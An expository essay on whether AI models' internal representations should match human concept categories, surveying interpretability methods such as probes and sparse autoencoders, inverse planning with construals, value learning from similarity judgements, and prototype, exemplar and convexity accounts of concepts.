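# Whether Human Concept Categories Are the Right Target for Aligning Model Representations

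## Concepts, model features and what it means for them to match

Concepts are the mental representations with which people group things and reason about them. Someone who has the concept "bird" can recognise an unfamiliar species as one, guess that it lays eggs and follow a conversation about it. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognisers and chatbots, also form internal representations that group their inputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until it does well at a task, and usually nobody specifies in advance which groupings it should form. These groupings may roughly match people's or be quite different. Researchers in psychology, machine learning and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) disagree about whether they should match.

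A category is the set of things a concept groups together, and the concept is whatever does the grouping. Most English speakers put a robin and a penguin in the category "bird" and leave out a bat and an aeroplane, although the bat and the aeroplane fly and the penguin doesn't. Two minds can agree on the category but differ in the concept. A child who goes by feathers and a zoologist who goes by descent will sort these four items the same way, but they will disagree about a feathered dinosaur.

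The gap can be wider with machines. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training photographs. A test containing only photographs of wolves in snow would have missed the problem.

A model may have concepts that humans have no name for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. This definition includes "a dog" and "the colour red", as well as units that people have no description for.

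### How a network turns a picture into numbers

Many vision models take in a colour photograph of a robin as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026), which uses bird photographs among other pictures, describes how a network processes such an image. The network cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the most common type of network today, a series of layers then revises these vectors, each layer adding to a running total. Another vector represents the whole image. Some networks compute it themselves, and for others researchers average the patch vectors.

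A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input, and each number is an activation. DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained without category labels, summarizes each picture as a vector of 1,536 numbers. Each picture is therefore a point in a 1,536-dimensional space, and the distance between the points for a picture of a robin and a picture of a penguin gives a rough measure of how similarly the model treats them.

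A feature is a direction or unit in this space that responds to some property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, meaning one entry in a list of activations. Single neurons often disappoint, because many of them respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. Much current work therefore looks at directions, which combine many entries. A direction φ is itself a list of weights, one per activation, and the strength of the feature in a representation *h* is the weighted sum φ·*h*. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a representation is approximately a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

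*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among them, while Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. A wider sense suits the present question, because whether features correspond to human concepts is in dispute.

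### Searching the numbers for a concept

To find out whether a representation contains "bird", a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The researcher labels photographs "bird" or "not bird", runs them through the network and records the activation vector *h* for each one. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for birds and negative for everything else, and tests the probe on photographs held back from the fitting. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced linear probes, reported that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

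A high probe score can overstate what a model represents. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so careful researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score. The answer may also be predictable from the input alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined a claim that the language model Llama-2 represents where places in New York City are. Probes on the smaller and larger versions of the model explained 22% and 36% of the variation in location, while a predictor that used only the spelling of the place names explained 33%.

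*ICON decomposition* (2026) stresses that a linear probe may recover a concept that plays no part in the model's predictions. Testing whether the concept affects those predictions requires an intervention, in which the concept's direction is erased or strengthened to see whether the output changes.

Probing starts from a concept that somebody already has. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In its basic form it computes

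*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ),  *ĥ* = *W*ₐ*z* + *b*ₐ,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, *z* records how active each dictionary entry is, and *ĥ* is the attempted reconstruction of *h*. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term punishes poor reconstruction, and the second punishes total activity, which pushes most entries of *z* to zero for any one picture. Researchers then look at the pictures that switch an entry on and try to name it.

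Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for DINOv2 with a dictionary of 12,288 features. They used images from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are arranged in a tree of broader and narrower groups. For each feature, they found the smallest group containing every class it fired on and computed the share of that group's classes it covered. At layer 24 of 40, one feature fired on seven species of bird and had a share of 0.119, which implies a group of about 59 classes, so it would be nearly useless as a detector of "bird". At layer 36, 90 features fired on more than one class and covered their whole group, including features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

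Some features of this kind affect what a model does. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that altering features for bird markings predictably changed the species that a classifier named. One problem with the method is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. A "bird" feature might not activate on penguins because a "penguin" feature activates instead, even though an ordinary probe still detects a bird. Barez and colleagues add that often fewer than half the features reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

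Sparsity does not guarantee that a feature matches a human concept. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can satisfy all the usual mathematical requirements without its entries matching anything people recognise. They also found that standard measures of interpretability correlated neither with one another nor with a score they had checked against human users. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects that published results tend to showcase successes. Examples of features that correspond to human concepts therefore do not show that most features do. Evaluations summarised in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting a concept that somebody has already named.

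### Match, readability and translatability

The claim that a model "has" the concept "bird" can be strong or weak. The strongest version is a match, meaning that the model's own features or similarity structure divide things as people do. A weaker version, readability, requires only that a simple map, usually a linear probe, can recover the concept from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Translatability is weaker still, requiring only that the concept be some function of the model's internal variables, however complicated.

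Three invented representations, each with just two numbers per item, show how these come apart.

| Relation to the concept "bird" | Robin | Penguin | Bat | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Readability without match | (1, 5) | (1, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 6) |
| Translatability without readability | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the top row, the robin is 1 unit from the penguin and 5 from the bat, so the birds are grouped together. In the middle row, the distances are reversed, so the flying things are grouped together and the penguin is apart from them. The first number alone still separates birds from non-birds perfectly, so a linear probe would succeed.

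In the bottom row, an item is a bird exactly when its two numbers are equal. No linear probe can express that rule. Suppose weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ put the birds above some cut-off *t* and the other items below it. The penguin scores 0, so *t* must be negative. The bat and the aeroplane score *w*₁ and *w*₂, which must both be below *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 2*t* < *t*. But the robin scores *w*₁ + *w*₂, which must be above *t*.

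There are examples of each kind in real networks. The whale feature in DINOv2 is among the cleanest matches in the literature, at least for the classes in ImageNet.

The best evidence that human concepts can be readable from a model's vectors without the model's similarities matching people's comes from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the least similar. The model's answer is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar vectors. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a linear transformation of the vectors, fitted to human answers, substantially raised agreement with people, including on pictures left out of the fitting. The vectors evidently already contained much of the information behind human judgements, but weighted it differently than people do. Concepts to do with animals and food were easy to recover,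 but those to do with sport or royalty were not.

The standard example of translatability without readability is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves alone. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip the opponent's discs when they trap them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that linear probes for whether a square is black, white or empty reach only about 75% accuracy, while non-linear probes reach about 98%. When they instead probed for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes passed 99%.

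It is easy to convert between the two descriptions. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. This is the same kind of rule as in the bottom row of the table, and a linear probe fails on it for the same reason. Garg repeated the measurement in 2026 and got 74.5% for the linear black-and-white probe. Guessing from where each player had placed discs, ignoring flips, gave about 80%, so the probe's score is no evidence that it was detecting the true colours.

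Interventions suggest that the model uses the concepts "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues added the directions for these concepts to the activations to simulate a flipped disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. These concepts suit the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) observes, the legality of a move depends only on whose disc is whose. Humans also distinguish between "mine" and "yours", but the earlier probes had tested for a different concept. This is a reason for caution when concluding from a failed probe that a model thinks in an alien way.

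It takes little for a model's representation to be translatable into human concepts. People can tell a robin from a bat by looking at a photograph, so "bird" is already some function of the pixels, and therefore of any representation that preserves them. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a sufficiently complex map can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement any scheme the researcher has in mind. In practice, the length of the translation and the computation it requires are what matter. Rane and colleagues warn that even similar representations do not guarantee that a model uses its concepts in a human-like way.

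### What "target" can mean

Human concepts can be a target for training. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes transforming a network's representations to fit people's odd-one-out answers, using 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. Early on, the researchers noticed a trade-off between agreement with people and usefulness for other tasks.

Human concept categories can also be used to measure a model without changing it. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 language models with similarity questions about 128 everyday things, such as a lion and a banjo, and scored how closely each model's resulting map of concepts resembled the human one. A low score doesn't by itself mean that anyone should retrain the model.

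Human concepts can also be the vocabulary in which people explain a model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that human experts have chosen, such as "has feathers" and "has a beak", and then derives its answer from those alone. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a vocabulary can be incomplete. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, expecting one to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver gets closer to both at once. The navigator's two concepts are sound, but without a third, depth, they appear to contradict each other.

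Training a model toward human concepts aims to make its representations match them, whereas an explanation that uses human concepts only has to be readable and refer to things the model actually uses. Someone could therefore reasonably want human concepts as a vocabulary for explanations but object to them as a training objective.

### Three positions

On one view, human concepts are the right target. People use their own concepts to give instructions, state values and check results, so a system that categorizes things differently may misunderstand all three. Rane and colleagues therefore argue that aligning concepts must come before aligning values.

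On a rival view, capable models will probably have concepts that people lack. A system with different data, sensors and tasks may learn distinctions that no human language has words for, and forcing its representations into human categories could discard that knowledge or merely hide it. People would then do better to learn some of the model's concepts, or to build translations between those concepts and their own.

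According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the environment leads many kinds of mind to roughly the same high-level concepts, because those concepts are useful summaries for predicting things at a distance. If birds form a real cluster in nature, people and models should both find it, and much of their agreement would arise without anyone training for it.

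## The argument that shared values require shared concepts

The case for human concepts as a target starts from values. Developers want AI systems to respect what people care about, and people think about what they care about in concepts such as "fair", "home" and "cruel". The argument has three steps:

1. What a person values depends on the concepts with which they understand their situation.
2. An observer who overlooks those concepts will misread the person's choices.
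3. A machine must therefore align its concepts with people's before it can align its values with theirs.

Rane and colleagues (2024) illustrate how values depend on concepts with the example of young children who do not yet have the adult concept of volume. When such a child sees the same amount of juice poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, the child believes the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want equal shares and still disagree about what a fair division is.

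The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the point more generally in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they can only infer, such as whether a smiling stranger is actually happy, even if they will never find out. The inputs to human values are therefore variables in people's models of the world, and some of those variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing outside the model.

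### Misreading Alice

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn the claim about misreading into mathematics. They use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores what happens, and learns to behave in ways that score well. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and works back to the reward function *R*. Given a path ζ that someone took, Bayes' rule says

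P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) P(*R*).

P(*R*) is how plausible the observer found *R* beforehand, and P(ζ | *R*) is the probability that a person with rewards *R* would take path ζ. To calculate P(ζ | *R*), standard methods assume that the person plans almost optimally with the true transition function *T*, which specifies what each action leads to.

People often plan with something simpler. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) that a planner forms a "construal", a reduced picture of the task that leaves out details not worth the mental effort. Their model predicted which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could later recall. Rane and colleagues therefore have the observer infer the rewards together with the person's construed transition function *T̃*:

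P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*).

In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

Some invented numbers show what an observer would conclude. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, the bakery opens onto the street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that on each trip people do what their preferences and beliefs imply with probability 0.95. The probability of seeing all three trips is then:

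| | Knows the building is unlocked | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Prefers the restaurant | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who assumes Alice sees the city as it is uses only the left-hand column and puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at 5%. An observer who starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely puts it at about 90%.

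Rane and colleagues simulated the same situation in grid mazes. Two coloured goals represented the shops, and pale "notches" in dark blocks represented the unlocked buildings. When the simulated walker ignored the notches and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the observer that inferred only rewards was confident but wrong about which goal the walker preferred, while the observer that also inferred the construal was right. When the walker understood the notches, the two observers did about equally well.

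They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal that walker preferred. In the hard case, 70% named the right goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the reward-only model's, but these correlations rest on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about construals when prompted, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do so unprompted.

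The paper also gives a bound on what an observer can lose by ignoring construals. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on reward one step later, and let |*R*|max be the largest reward in absolute size. The two observers each learn a way of acting, and on the real task the values of these differ by at most

γ|*R*|max / (1 − γ)² × max‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁,

where the last factor runs from 0 to 2 and measures how far the construed results of an action depart from the true ones. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, but it is no help with Alice. In her picture, walking into the unlocked building always fails, while in reality it always succeeds, so the last factor is 2. No two ways of acting can differ in value by more than 2|*R*|max / (1 − γ) anyway, and the bound is higher than that whenever γ is above one half. The support for the claim about misreading comes from the examples and simulations.

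Attributing unusual preferences to people does not always fix the standard method. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, using a simulated driver who tended not to notice ice. They let a reward-only observer fit a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones, along with the driver's randomness and patience. The fitted model still did not reproduce the driver's behavior. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal. A richer set of possible rewards might have done better.

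They also scaled the method up to ten road scenes from a dataset recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Their program could reliably recover the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving. Nobody has yet shown that it works on human drivers. In a simpler grid world, a bias to ignore parked cars was harder to recover than one to ignore cones, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that the simulated drivers paid attention to parked cars despite the bias.

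### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether a program learns people's values faster, and makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning, if it groups actions the way people do.

They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. One group of 200 people rated how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. The learning program received a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose from ten actions and received a score based on the human ratings. It trained on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

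The program estimates the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In the version that Wynn and colleagues analyse mathematically, its estimates are

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*,

where *y* lists the scores of the actions it has tried, *K* holds the similarities among those actions, and *K*\* holds their similarities to the new ones. If the program's similarities differ from people's, the estimates go wrong, and errors in *K*\* do more damage than errors in *K*.

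The experimental results were consistent with this argument. Across the 20 models, the correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and its average morality score on new actions was 0.63. The correlation was 0.77 using only the similarities between old and new actions, and 0.50 using only those among old actions. For eight of the other nine scales, the overall correlation was between 0.23 and 0.61. On the remaining scale, which measured how difficult an action is, human-like similarities did not help with new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

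The control used similarities based on the length of each description. With these, the program chose 438 immoral actions in 1,000 rounds with new actions, compared with 18 when it used human similarities. But the length-based similarities did better during practice when the score to be learned was the length of the description, so human similarities aren't best for every task.

These results have limitations. People may rate two actions as similar partly because both are wrong, so the human table may already contain some of the values the program is supposed to learn. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and people elsewhere may group actions differently. When nine chat models played the game directly, most averaged less than one immoral action per run, and the correlation between human-like similarities and average score fell to 0.1. Wynn and colleagues attribute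 the drop to a ceiling effect and describe human-like representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)".

The program also has to generalise by similarity alone, because it cannot change its table. Suppose a learner's vectors put robins near bats and far from penguins, and it is taught that robins deserve protection. If it generalises only by distance, it will protect bats before penguins. A learner that can reweight its features needs only a few more examples to pick out the birds, provided that "bird" can be read from its vectors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a match helps a learner with fixed similarities and little feedback, but weaker evidence about large networks that adjust their features as they learn.

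### Representing a concept without thinking in it

In the joint model of Rane and colleagues, the observer has a fuller picture of the city than Alice does. It knows all along that the building is unlocked, and treats her picture as a hypothesis about her. If it had adopted her picture as its own, it could not have told her about the way in. The observer in the driving study likewise sees every car and works out which ones the driver is missing, as a safety system would need to do to warn the driver.

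The argument supports a weaker requirement than its conclusion suggests. People's values depend on their concepts, but that fact alone requires nothing of the model. To avoid misreading people, a model must be able to express their concepts in its own variables (translatability) and use them to predict what people will do. Readability serves a separate purpose, letting people check with a simple probe what the model has inferred about them. Match is necessary only for a model that generalises by fixed similarities, as the learner built by Wynn and colleagues does.

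The formal results also concern a narrower problem than the word "concept" implies. Alice has the concept of an unlocked building but is mistaken about this one. The researchers hand-coded the possible construals into the observer, so the right answer was always among its hypotheses. An observer that could not express the person's concept would have failed, but nobody tested one. The concepts also did not have to come first, although the word "prerequisite" suggests they do, because the joint model infers Alice's beliefs and preferences together from the same three trips.

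A defender of human concepts can reply that predicting people in familiar situations is too easy a test. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about far more than their actions can reveal, so a machine must extrapolate from a small sample. A concept that a model learned only to predict past choices might fit those choices but fail in new situations, perhaps where the stakes are highest.

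How serious this is depends on the concept. A parent can predict a child's complaints about juice in unfamiliar glasses because the child's idea of "more" follows a simple rule about height, which the parent doesn't have to believe. It is harder to predict what someone will call "cruel", which philosophers call a thick concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term to Bernard Williams and applies it to concepts that combine evaluation with description. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks such concepts irreducible must also hold that they are "shapeless", meaning that cruel acts, for example, have no common pattern that can be stated without evaluative terms. If that is right, a model that had only a list of physical and social facts about past cruel acts would have no rule to apply to the next case.

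Newer work suggests that descriptions of values are a poor guide to what models do with them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, one value at a time, and measured how each training run changed the models' adherence to the other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted this spillover, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between a model's activations when it applied the two values predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89.

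This only partly helps the defender. It shows that a developer who relies on the wording of two values may badly misjudge how training on one will affect the other. But the study measured the similarity of the descriptions with a text-embedding program, not human judgements, and the same program gave much better predictions when it compared examples of behaviour. The study therefore leaves open whether the models' value concepts differ from people's. Its remedy was also to use the models' own representations, without making them more human.

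The defender is right that a translation has to hold up in unfamiliar cases, and some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably train one that does. But matching human categories on familiar items doesn't guarantee success in unfamiliar cases either, since a model may identify wolves by the snow behind them. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) makes a more modest claim, that human-like representations could serve as "pre-conditioning" for more targeted work on values. The results of Wynn and colleagues fit this claim well.

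### Repairing misunderstandings in conversation

People cooperate even when their concepts differ, largely because they can talk. Rane and colleagues (2024) stress that if one person pictures a red, sweet apple and another a green, tart one, they can use a single sentence to clarify which they mean. The researchers want AI systems to be able to have the same kind of exchange, and they doubt that current training on human rankings of a model's behaviour makes its concepts more like people's.

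Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, describe how such repairs could work. In their example, someone asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text, which also fits the request. If the person replies that the poster is now too childish, the system has to infer whether the problem is the colours, the typeface or the pictures, and may spoil something that was already fine.

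Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system display its working interpretation as a list of attributes, values, constraints and priorities that the person can edit. The person might add "amount of text" to the list, rank readability above novelty, or ask the system to imagine a child seeing the poster from across a hallway. The exchange stops when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task. They call this "task-sufficient" alignment and say that it does not require identical representations.

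The framework has not yet been tested with users. Its three worked cases reinterpret problems that users had with earlier systems, and the list on the screen does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. Repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. The person who asked for the poster can see the cartoons, but Alice may never learn that an observer thinks she loves fast food.

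## Prototypes and graded membership

A developer who wants a model to share people's concept "bird" needs to know what that concept consists of. The oldest answer, called the classical view, is that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried adult man. On this view, membership is all or nothing, and no member is a better example than another.

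In 1953, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody can find a feature common to everything people call a "game", and that games instead resemble one another as relatives do, through many overlapping similarities. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch based experiments on this idea of family resemblance. In one, 209 English speakers rated how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 to 7. Robins and canaries were rated as more typical birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as more typical furniture than clocks and vases (described in Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*).

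Typicality ratings predict many other behaviours. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. They also learn a category faster from typical examples, and are more willing to extend a new fact to all birds if they learned it about a typical bird, such as a robin.

Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) looked for the source of the typicality ratings. They asked people to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, such as fruit and vehicles. At most one attribute in each category applied to all 20 members. Rosch and Mervis then gave each item a family resemblance score, which was higher when more members shared its attributes. Within each category, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.94 with the typicality ratings.

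### Averages and remembered examples

One explanation is that people compare an item with a prototype, a summary of the category's most characteristic properties. In the simplest mathematical version, items are points in a space of properties and a category's prototype is the average of its members. A person puts a new item *x* in the category whose prototype *p* has the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *p*).

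According to exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, people store individual examples and never compute an average. In a common version, the similarity between *x* and a stored example *a* is e^(−*d*(*x*, *a*)), which is 1 for identical items and falls quickly with distance. If *S*(*x*, *A*) is the sum of these similarities over all stored members of category *A*, the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is

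P(*A* | *x*) = *S*(*x*, *A*) / (*S*(*x*, *A*) + *S*(*x*, *B*)).

The prototype and exemplar rules can disagree. Suppose a child judges animals only by how much they swim, on a scale from 0 to 10. The child knows three birds, a robin (0), a sparrow (1) and a penguin (8), and three mammals, a dog (3), a beaver (5) and an otter (7). The bird prototype is at 3 and the mammal prototype is at 5. A second penguin, also at 8, is nearer to the mammal prototype, so under the prototype rule the child calls it a mammal. Under the exemplar rule, its summed similarity is about 1.00 to the birds and 0.42 to the mammals, so the child calls it a bird with probability 0.70.

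Typicality ratings alone cannot decide between prototype and exemplar theories, because both predict them. A robin is closer than a penguin to the average bird, and it also has a closer neighbour among the stored examples. In laboratory studies, exemplar models have often fitted people's choices better, although prototype models do well early in learning and with large categories. A developer who matched a model's category averages to people's could therefore still leave atypical members, such as penguins, in the wrong place.

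### Where similarity falls short

Graded ratings do not show that a concept is graded. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) reports that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, even after agreeing that a number is either odd or not. Typicality evidently reflects something besides the rule for membership, perhaps how easily an example comes to mind. A model whose similarities reproduced the ratings would put 447 at the margins of the odd numbers, which is undesirable in a model that has to do arithmetic.

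Combined concepts cause a different problem, which Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised in 1981. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Taking the lower of the two typicality scores, or their average, can't produce that result. A model that matches people's typicality judgments for "pet" and for "fish" therefore may not match them for "pet fish".

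Lawrence Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Children, photograph albums and jewellery all belong to this category but have little else in common, yet people agree that some members are better examples than others. No fixed map of similarities could group the members of every such category together, because the similarities would have to change with the person's goal. Similarity judgements collected without specifying a goal are therefore an incomplete target.

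Causal beliefs can override similarity when people categorise things. Lance Rips (1989) asked people about a round object whose size was midway between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. They judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that a mint fixes the size of coins. According to what psychologists call the theory theory, such explanatory beliefs make a concept coherent. *Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) presents this view alongside the prototype and exemplar accounts. A model could reproduce people's similarity judgements perfectly and still classify the object as a quarter.

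This counts against treating a table of similarities as the whole concept, but not against using human concepts as a target. Someone who wants a model to share the concept "coin" has to test what it infers about coins as well as measure distances between vectors.

### Prototypes and convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gave the prototype view a geometric form that researchers can look for in networks. In his theory, a mind represents things in a conceptual space whose dimensions are qualities that matter to people. Natural properties occupy convex regions, meaning any point on the straight line between two members is also a member. *Y & X* (2026) illustrates this with "blue", a region covering certain ranges of hue, saturation and lightness.

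Prototypes lead to convex regions by a short argument. An item *x* is nearer to prototype *p* than to a rival *q* when ‖*x* − *p*‖² < ‖*x* − *q*‖², which simplifies to

2*x*·(*q* − *p*) < ‖*q*‖² − ‖*p*‖².

The left side is linear in *x*, so the points nearer to *p* lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a line segment between any two of them never crosses it. With several other prototypes, the category is the overlap of several such regions, which is also convex. The exemplar rule can produce categories that aren't convex. In the swimming example, it classifies animals at 0 and 8 as birds and some animals between them as mammals.

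Convexity also makes the pet fish problem less serious. If "pet" and "fish" are convex regions, their overlap is also convex, and a guppy can be at its centre while being near the edge of both regions.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues measured convexity in networks for images, text, audio, human movement and medical images. In one test, they linked each item to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path through these links between two items of the same class, and measured how much of the path stayed inside the class. Every network scored well above the level for random labels, and training on the class labels generally raised the score.

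Some convexity results from how these networks are built. They end in a linear classifier, and Tětková and colleagues prove that the regions it assigns to different labels are always convex in the last layer under the straight-line definition. This holds for any linear classifier, whatever its categories. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which interprets concepts in the vision model DINO as convex regions in Gärdenfors's sense, mentions attention as another source. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of an input, produces weighted averages, which always fall within the convex region spanned by its inputs. Convexity in the earlier layers is therefore more informative than in the last, but it may still be partly due to the architecture.

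Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us*, an article from the researchers' university, describes convexity as a predictor of how well a model will learn a category, but the relationship is weak. In the 2023 version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, the correlation between a class's convexity before training on labels and the model's later accuracy on it was 0.22 or 0.24, depending on the measure, or about 5% of the variation. The supplement to the published version gives 27% for all kinds of data together, but only 7% for 1,000 image classes and 1% for spoken digits.

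Convexity is also a poor measure of agreement with people. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) examined six vision models on 27 broad human categories and on the odd-one-out task. Training the models to classify images raised convexity in the last layer by an average of 27 percentage points, but raised agreement with people by only 0.6. In the large version of BEiT, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while agreement fell from 37.0% to 36.3%. Guessing would give 33%, and people agree with one another 67% of the time. Refitting the vectors to human answers raised convexity in five of the six original models, but only by a few points. A network can evidently represent human categories as largely convex regions and still arrange those regions differently from how people would.

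### Rosch's categories inside language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the lists from two of Rosch's studies and a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the vectors inside more than 40 language models. Most of these models are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it, as chatbots do. The others include encoders such as BERT, which use the words on both sides, and two older programs, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector. The study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 because their vectors are not public.

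The researchers took each item's vector at the model's input, before any context, and at every later layer after the model had read a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then divided the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, using k-means, an algorithm that tries to keep each point as close as possible to the average of its group. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

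The score was about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched decoders a hundred times its size. In one decoder, OLMo-7B, agreement rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and improved slowly after that.

The models clearly capture human categories to some extent, but the exact scores may be unreliable. The researchers chose each model's best layer by how well it agreed with people, which tends to raise the score. They also report an average input score of about 0.45, although no input score in their appendix is above 0.29.

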